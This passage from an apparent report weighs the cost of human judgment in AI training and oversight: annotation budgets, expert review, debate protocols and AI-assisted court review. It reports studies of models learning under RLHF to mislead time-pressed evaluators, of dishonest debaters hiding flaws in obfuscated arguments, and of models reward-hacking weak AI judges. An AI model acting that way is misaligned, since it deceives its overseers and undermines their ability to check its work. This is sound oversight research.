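| Training compute | $360 | $500,000 |
| Training examples | 600 | about 140,000 |
| Estimated annotation cost | $60,000 | $14 million |
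| Annotation relative to compute | 167 times | 28 times |
| Price per example at which the two are equal | $0.60 | $3.57 |

The annotation costs estimate what people would charge, not what the developers paid. Zhu and Kang point out that people would still cost more than computing if the price were ten times lower. But the last row shows that this comparison depends heavily on people writing the examples. At AutoGym's price of $2 to $5 per generated task, 140,000 tasks would cost $280,000 to $700,000, about the same as MiniMax-M1's training compute. Generated tasks may not be good substitutes for the data MiniMax used, so this calculation tests the price assumption, not the quality of the result.

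The 3.1 figure has other weaknesses. Labelling companies' revenue can include work for customers who trained none of the models in the comparison, and work on models that were never released. It also excludes labelling by developers' own staff and by smaller companies. These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, which they attribute largely to Mercor's rapid growth. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and growth at that rate would imply only about $10 million in 2023, so the figure probably doesn't measure growth in total spending. Zhu and Kang don't expect such rates to continue.

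The largest problem with the comparison is that it sets a full year of labelling revenue against the computing cost of final training runs only, although developers also use labels in experiments and failed runs. If computing for those experiments and failed runs cost more than 2.1 times as much as the final runs, total computing would cost more than labelling.

The research organisation Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first three quarters of 2025. That is 284 times the reported cost of training MiniMax-M1, although it also covers the company's other models. Zhu and Kang's hypothetical $14 million for annotation would be about a tenth of that spending. Their estimate is more useful for the narrower question of whether new human data costs more than one additional training run, which it clearly can for small models like SkyRL-SQL.

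Estimates of spending on training environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC puts spending much lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year, expected to grow three to five times into 2026.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. Even $1 billion for environments would be about a quarter of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure isn't limited to training.

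Whether the expert or the computing costs more for an individual task depends on how long the attempts are and how often developers reuse the task. Mechanize estimates that one use will soon cost $480 in computing, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Five uses would cost $2,400, well above the $500 to $1,000 it costs to have an expert write the task. Mechanize has a commercial interest in persuading developers to pay for better tasks, and it bases its token count on extrapolating a trend in which attempts grow fivefold each year. With attempts of 20,000 tokens, one use would cost about $19 and five would cost $96, so the expert would cost at least five times as much as the computing.

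## Expert review of long documents and work products

A program can test whether code runs, but no simple test can show whether a summary captures the plot of a novel or a contract clause protects a client. Someone has to read the work, and often the material it is based on, so a single judgment can take much longer than the system took to produce the work.

### Summarising books in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (OpenAI, 2021) describes training GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. To judge a summary properly, a labeller would have had to read the book, which took over 12 hours on average. Writing a summary took at least another hour.

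The researchers therefore split each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers compared each summary only with the text it summarised, which was either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries.

Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took 1.5. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the average time per comparison, including reading, down to 1.8 minutes. The researchers estimated that reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. In the time labellers took to produce about 100,000 labels, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

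The finished summaries were much worse than human ones on average, although labellers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 points out of 7. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned the presidency. Some faults came from splitting the task. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who sees only that passage can't reliably catch such a mistake, or notice that a minor detail will solve a mystery 200 pages later.

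Mistakes in the early summaries also carried over into the later ones. Labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so feedback on the later steps was noisier. This may be one reason training on every level of the process worked no better than training on only the opening passages and their combined summary.

Even with the task split, people still had to read whole books to measure how far the summaries fell short. For the final evaluation, two labellers read each of 40 new books, which would have taken about 960 hours in total at 12 hours per book for each labeller.

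### Lawyers judging legal documents

Legal documents are much shorter than novels, but judging them takes expertise. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge AI-written work on 30 realistic tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising an indemnification clause. The lawyers scored each document on some tasks against a rubric, a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for the task, and chose the better of two documents on others.

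The researchers needed documents whose quality ranking they knew in advance, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each one at one of three levels (excellent, good or intermediate) on six criteria, including precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three or compared them in three pairs.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
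|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time | 4.73 min | 1.92 min |
| Higher level ranked first, single judgments | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, pooled judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |

The pairwise choices were faster and closer to the intended order. Guessing would rank the higher level first 50% of the time, so a single pair of rubric scores did little better than chance. For the last row, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task before ranking the three levels. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

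The rubrics often failed to separate the documents. When the researchers compared documents at different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Different rubrics might have separated them better. Unlike a pairwise choice, a rubric also shows where a document falls short.

The work took 242 hours in total, excluding 56 records of over 30 minutes each. The researchers had suggested spending no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, but most lawyers took far less. The reported differences in length suggest that the three documents for a task typically totaled about 4,500 words, which would take 19 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three pairwise choices at the median speed take less than 6 minutes, so the lawyers must often have skimmed.

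The lawyers could also have used length as a shortcut. In 99.3% of pairs, the higher-level document was also the longer one, so someone who always chose the longer document would have picked the higher-level one more often than any of the lawyers did. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the weaker document replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

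A simple model separates the two effects. If length adds L to the preference for the excellent document in the first test and subtracts L in the second, and all other differences add Q both times, then

50% + Q + L = 70.3% and 50% + Q − L = 43.7%.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance. This effect of length isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs. The rewritten documents may also have differed in ways other than length.

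Lawyers did slightly better when they took longer. Their pairwise choices matched the intended order in 70.8% of cases when they took at least the median time and 64.9% when they were faster. For rubric scores, the figures were 54.4% and 53.7%. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned lawyers to work quickly or slowly. Unexpectedly, lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of pairwise choices, compared with 74.3% for those with 4 to 7 years. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have valued different qualities from those the researchers had asked the model to vary.

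### Grading a day's work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured expert review of larger pieces of work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and many of the tasks require spreadsheets, slides or design files. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly take an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages.

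To grade a model, an expert in the occupation compared its work with a human professional's, with neither labeled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first comparison for a given task took 109 minutes and cost about $86. GPT-5 did the work in about 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than a professional, so a first review took about 24 times as long as GPT-5 took to produce the work.

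Evaluation alone takes many expert hours. The researchers collected three attempts from each model on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work at an hour each. Training would take far more, because a single step with 64 comparisons would need 116 expert hours at 109 minutes each and cost about $5,500. The coding agents' training steps, by comparison, took about six minutes and needed no human judging.

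Review time also limits how much a finished model can save its users. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. The average time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time a professional needs, and w is the share of attempts that graders preferred to the human version. For GPT-5, w was 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. A model that worked instantly would save another 4.5 minutes, but halving the review time would save 54.

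OpenAI therefore built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

The researchers still recommend human experts, although the five-point gap is small. The grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models, and the researchers point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. More grading would only repeat such a bias, as with model-written preference labels. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because they required internet access.

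### What haste can cost

A model trained on hurried judgments might learn to produce work that only looks right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people with limited time could judge a model's work before and after training.

In one task, a model read a question about a long text, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator reading 240 words a minute could cover about a fifth of a text in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

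The researchers trained models with three rewards. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before / after | Wrong outputs accepted, before / after |
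|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was barely more likely to be correct. They checked it for at least as long as before training, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

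The study doesn't show how many errors a few more minutes would have prevented, because no group of evaluators had a longer limit. The time limit didn't affect the training either, because it applied only to the final evaluators and not to the people whose judgments trained the first reward model.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the question-answering results. They found in the code that the reward model was never given the text behind each question, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being correct. The model in training was given only the beginning of the text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o. When they reran the original training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

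They then repeated the experiment with the chatbot-preference reward, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore greatly affected what the model learned, but the decline in the original experiment also depended on other details of the set-up.

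Chandna and colleagues retrained only in this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people.

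In a reply included in the same version, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, to simulate people who have too little time to check long references. On that reading, the question-answering experiment represents an extreme case of time pressure, in which the judge reads none of the source. It supports the conclusion that rewarding arguments without checking them can teach a model to persuade, but it doesn't show that a typical three-minute judgment is equally harmful, since a hurried person can still look up a quotation or a key passage.

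### Many quick judgments or a few careful ones

A hypothetical example shows when quick judgments are a good use of expert time. A team has 100 expert hours to find the better report in each of 100 pairs. A careful comparison takes an hour and is right 85% of the time, while a quick one takes 4 minutes and is right 65% of the time. For each pair, the team can therefore use either one careful judgment or the majority of 15 quick ones.

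If each quick judgment is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 15,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15 judgments. With p = 0.65, this gives 89%, so the quick judgments beat the careful one.

Now suppose that the worse report in 10% of the pairs contains a persuasive mistake, such as an invented statistic. Quick readers choose correctly on only 20% of these pairs and on 70% of the others. Their average accuracy is still 65%, but their errors are no longer independent. On the pairs with a persuasive mistake, the majority is right only 0.4% of the time, because the same mistake misleads most readers.

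| Pairs with a persuasive mistake | One quick judgment | Majority of 15 quick judgments | One careful judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 89% | 85% |
| 10% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| 50% | 45% | 48% | 85% |

When 10% of the pairs contain a persuasive mistake, quick judgments still seem a reasonable trade-off. But a system trained on them gets more reward when it makes persuasive mistakes, so it is likely to make more of them. If half the pairs contain one, the majority vote is right slightly less than half the time, and even unlimited quick judgments would raise its accuracy only to 50%. The example assumes that careful readers remain right 85% of the time, which would be too optimistic if the system also learned to fool them.

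The team could instead collect one quick judgment on each of 1,500 different pairs, as OpenAI mostly did for its Reddit summaries. Training the reward model across many pairs then helps average out reviewers' individual errors, but errors they share remain a problem.

Individual lawyers chose correctly 66.9% of the time, and pooling their choices produced a nearly perfect ranking. But when the researchers reversed the lengths, making the excellent document the shorter one, the lawyers chose it less than half the time. Pooling more judgments like these would make the longer document win more consistently. If the added length was mostly padding, a model trained on those choices would learn to pad.

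A team can also combine the two kinds of judgment, using most of its hours for quick judgments and the rest for careful checks of a random sample. If 10% of pairs contain persuasive mistakes, a sample of 10 pairs has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. The team would need to repeat the check during training, because the share of such mistakes can grow.

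The same approach works for automatic graders, and choosing the sample well can save expert time. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a grader agrees with experts, some of whom charge up to $500 an hour. Other language models first score every item. The program then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts label only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5% fewer expert labels than random selection for the same accuracy, and it saved up to $1,042 on a medical dataset. It uses agreement between models as a guide to agreement with people, so it may not help find mistakes that all the models share.

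## Debate and AI assistance for human judges

Carefully checking a random sample of fixed size takes the same number of hours however much an AI system produces, but the sample covers a smaller share of the work as output grows. Suppose a team can spend 100 hours a week reading at 240 words a minute, or 1.44 million words in total. If its AI systems write 144 million words a week, the team reads 1% of them and has one minute of reading time for every 24,000 words written. If the systems write ten times as much and the team stays the same size, it has one minute for every 240,000.

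Reward models can evaluate the work that people don't read, but they can't extend judgments that people are unable to make. Random checks are also unreliable, because if the work contains only one serious mistake, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including it. The human-to-machine time ratio therefore raises the question of whether AI systems can direct human oversight to where each minute matters most. Much of the research on this question concerns *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

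### How a debate narrows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and the systems improve by playing against each other, as Go programs do. After training, developers can use the answers without holding debates, so the method needs human time only during training.

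*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system, the author, writes a large change to a software project, and a second system, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step and arrives at the right value. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

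The judge never reads most of the code, but the verdict is still evidence about the whole change because training rewards the critic for finding the most damaging fault. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues write, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how slowly the judge's work can grow. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must state how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 173. At least one figure is wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong figure and Alice splits it again. After ten splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, for example that 1,003 is prime. The judge finds that 1,003 is 17 × 59, and Bob wins. The judge has checked ten sums and one number instead of more than a thousand numbers,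 and doubling the range would add only one more split.

With perfect play, debates like this let a judge with limited computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels.

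They also expected people to have too little time to judge every debate, and suggested leaving most of them to a reward model.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved similar results for debaters with realistic limits. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

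"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" describes a task as a procedure with T steps, some mechanical and others requiring a human judgment on a text of length l. It proves that a debate can answer any yes-or-no question that such a procedure can answer, with work on the order of T log T for the debaters and l log T for the judge. The number of human judgments is constant, so it stays the same if the procedure grows from a thousand steps to a million.

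In the debate, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge's work includes a log T term because Bob identifies the step by number, which takes about 10 binary digits for a thousand steps and 20 for a million. The theorem also allows cross-examination, in which the judge questions separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers.

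Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with m elementary operations, log₂ m + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads one debater's pointer to a single operation, then that operation's claimed result and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. The paper starts from the premise that human time is valuable, but it doesn't measure time, and one bit can stand for a judgment that takes a second or a day.

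People also don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem in the 2023 paper treats each human judgment as random, with some probability of a "yes". A number K measures how sensitive the procedure is to these probabilities. If every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The debate then needs on the order of K² human judgments, again regardless of T.

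Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge that one study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

Even a constant number of judgments can be large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers about the disputed step, where d is 150K, rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million answers. People took 57 seconds each to judge short chat replies, and at that rate the answers would take about 315,000 hours. The constants are there to make a proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer answers. For very sensitive procedures, K can grow in proportion to T, which eliminates the saving.

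Both theorems assume that a person with enough time could check the complete argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step. The theorems allow human judgments to vary at random, but if people consistently misjudge the disputed step, the wrong side can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Arguments with hidden flaws

Writing out every step is demanding. In the programming example, the author would have to write documentation that already answered any plausible criticism of the code. Debaters could instead expand only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting example, but this allows *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts, at least one of which is false, so that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but loses because they can't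 point to the error. This happened in earlier experiments.

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, addresses this weakness. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice must then choose a part and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong, and Bob wins. He needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

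This protection also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments by giving many parts low probabilities. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found the error and corrected it in a revised version dated July 2026.

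*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the 2025 protocol's guarantee, which was that false arguments are caught on average over many questions. The new protocol works for each question individually, and it also lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers meet this standard but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from her two-thirds, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance, (1/6)/(2/3), of finding an error. If she says that 50 of 99 papers meet the standard, a single error would reverse the result. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol lets him reject the argument instead.

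If each paper's correctness depends on a similar vote, and so on through five levels, Bob's chance of following a false statement all the way down is at least 1 in 1,024. He would need several thousand attempts to be fairly sure of succeeding, far fewer than the about 9.5 billion endpoints in the full tree of claims. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol requiring substantially less work from the debaters must make further assumptions about how human judgments behave.

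### Debates about hidden texts

The theory is about the number of judgments, but whether debate saves time also depends on how long people take to follow an argument and how often it misleads them. In most of the experiments, researchers measured accuracy and text length rather than how long judging took.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote short passages from it. The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

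Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, about a third fewer than the 4.0 for consultancies. But debaters wrote more per round, so the experts' statements in a debate totaled only about 11% fewer characters. A session of either kind came to roughly 1,000 words, which takes about 4 minutes to read, compared with perhaps 20 minutes for the whole story. The 4 minutes don't include the judge's time for thinking and writing questions.

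The researchers scored judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the session. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure consultancies were worse than no help. Stopping early also contributed to errors. In a third of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had ended the session after one round or just after changing sides, before anyone could reply.

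When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They generated up to 16 versions of each statement and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. With AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did.

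A program checked every quotation against the story, so the judges didn't have to. Transcripts had at most 900 words, which would take just under 4 minutes to read, while a typical story would take about 22 minutes. In other research, people who read the stories answered this kind of question correctly 89% of the time. Debate therefore gave nearly the same accuracy for about a sixth of the reading.

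In both studies, though, judges lacked information that they could have understood. Finding the right passage for someone is different from helping them judge work that they couldn't assess even with all the information.

### When deferring works as well

An assistant can also waste a person's time. If a model answers 75% of two-choice questions correctly, a person who always accepts its answer is right 75% of the time and needs no time to think. Suppose instead that the person overrules a share a of the model's right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the person's accuracy is

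p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Letting a person overrule a model is better than always deferring to it only if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right, a is the rate at which the person overrules right answers, and b is the rate at which they overrule wrong ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, the person must overrule wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate of right ones. At 95%, the rate must be more than 19 times as high, so human reviewers have to become more discerning as models improve if their review is to add anything.

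In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which they told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

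In the second study, people read long answers from the model and checked them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims. The guidance did not help overall either. In both groups, the time spent on research made people more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones, but no better at finding errors.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people and the chatbot working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful once a model can answer every question its users can.

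### A larger test with unfamiliar facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate took at most about two and a half minutes to read.

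Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy. These percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people for debate, and 41 and then 39 from 80 people for consultancy. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant. But the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of the rise would be expected even if everyone had guessed after the debate. Guessing alone would produce a final score at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

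Combining people's verdicts in a vote weighted by each person's confidence had a larger effect, raising group accuracy from 45.83% to 65.28%, although every extra voter adds human time. Discussion after the debate took another 3 to 10 minutes per person and made no real difference to accuracy, which was 62.99% before it and 62.20% after.

Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among people who judged alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Those at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of these judges. A developer who kept only their verdicts would need to collect about 3.6 judgments for each one used.

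Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the judges were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop could be due to chance. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most AI judges were still far more accurate than the people. A judge who always accepted GPT-5.2's first answer would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for people who had read a debate. The models had probably learned many of these facts in training, so the result may not carry over to questions that no model can yet answer. But it does show that a gain in human accuracy doesn't by itself justify the human time. Carro and colleagues also note that their questions required little reasoning and that no subject experts had checked the statements.

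### Help with court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) measured how long reviewers took in a trial of an AI legal assistant. It studied debt cases in which the person being sued never responds, so the court has to check the creditor's claim without hearing from the other side. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff spend about 4 minutes on each case, and the files average 55 pages. Of 188 sampled cases that the court had approved, 4% had defects serious enough that it should have refused them.

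The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with a 10-minute limit per case. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. Half of them had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation for each requirement and linked it to highlighted lines in the files.

The assistant reduced the average time per requirement by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The other figures in the table are calculated from these results and from the accuracy for each requirement.

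| | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Human time per requirement | 49.4 s | 36.6 s | none |
| Human time per case | 5.8 min | 4.3 min | none |

Students with the assistant made 43% more correct decisions per minute. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment, because checking the right line once the assistant has found it is much quicker than looking for it.

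The last column makes the benefit of human review look smaller. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time, so the students' 4.3 minutes per case added about one percentage point, a difference Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. Average accuracy may understate the value of the students' review, since wrongly approving a case can cost someone part of their wages. The study had too few cases with serious defects to measure this well. Unassisted students rejected 8 of 11, and assisted students rejected 9.

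The court might not save time, because its staff already spend less time per case than the assisted students did, but it could still make fewer mistakes. The researchers plan a year-long study there, which should also show whether people check the recommendations less carefully as they get used to them.

### Debates judged by models

Developers could have a weaker model, rather than a person, judge each debate between stronger models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this as a way to produce reward labels. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Automatic checks supplied the right answer, so the researchers could measure the judge's accuracy.

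One study compared debate with a version that had no critic, using five pairs of models. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Debate had no clear effect in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

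Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If the same were true of human judges, they could read an answer and one criticism instead of a whole debate. But Elasky and colleagues had no human judges, so they didn't measure human time or show that people would respond as the model did. Their tasks also had automatic scorers, so training on them wouldn't need human verdicts. The method might save human time on tasks without such scorers, but there the model's verdicts are hard to check.

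A critic can also help during training. In a test on mathematics problems, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model quickly learned to fool a weaker AI judge that had no critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training. But unless the researchers placed limits on the model and the critic, the critic might learn to fool the judge instead.

### Minutes saved and minutes added

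The best evidence that AI assistance makes human judgment time more productive comes from the hidden-story debates and the court files. With debate, judges did about a sixth of the reading and were nearly as accurate as people who had read the stories. The legal assistant raised correct decisions per minute by a factor of 1.4. In both cases, the AI system pointed people to a quotation or a highlighted line that they could check faster than they could have found it themselves.

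Other results support the view that assistance shifts people's effort from judging answers to judging arguments, and adds minutes. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, extra arguments and research guidance gave no overall advantage. The consultancies in the 2023 study scored worse than an immediate guess, and the group discussions after Carro and colleagues' debates took up to 10 minutes without improving accuracy. People in these studies mostly had more claims to weigh, often with no quick way to settle them. This fits the theory, which predicts savings only when the argument ends in a step the judge can decide correctly. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied only whether the argument ended in such a step.

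Even a sixfold saving may be too small for training. Reading every log from one six-minute step of the coding runs would take about 133 person-hours. If a 900-word debate could replace each of the 128 logs, reading would still take 8 person-hours, so nearly 80 people would have to read at once to keep pace with the machines. No study has timed people judging debates about such long pieces of work. Short debates could save expert reviewers much time, but they would also give a persuasive system more control over what reviewers read.

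People would therefore judge only a small fraction of the debates, and a reward model would have to judge the rest, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The human time saved would depend on how reliably a model can judge debates between stronger systems, and on how often people have to check its judgments.
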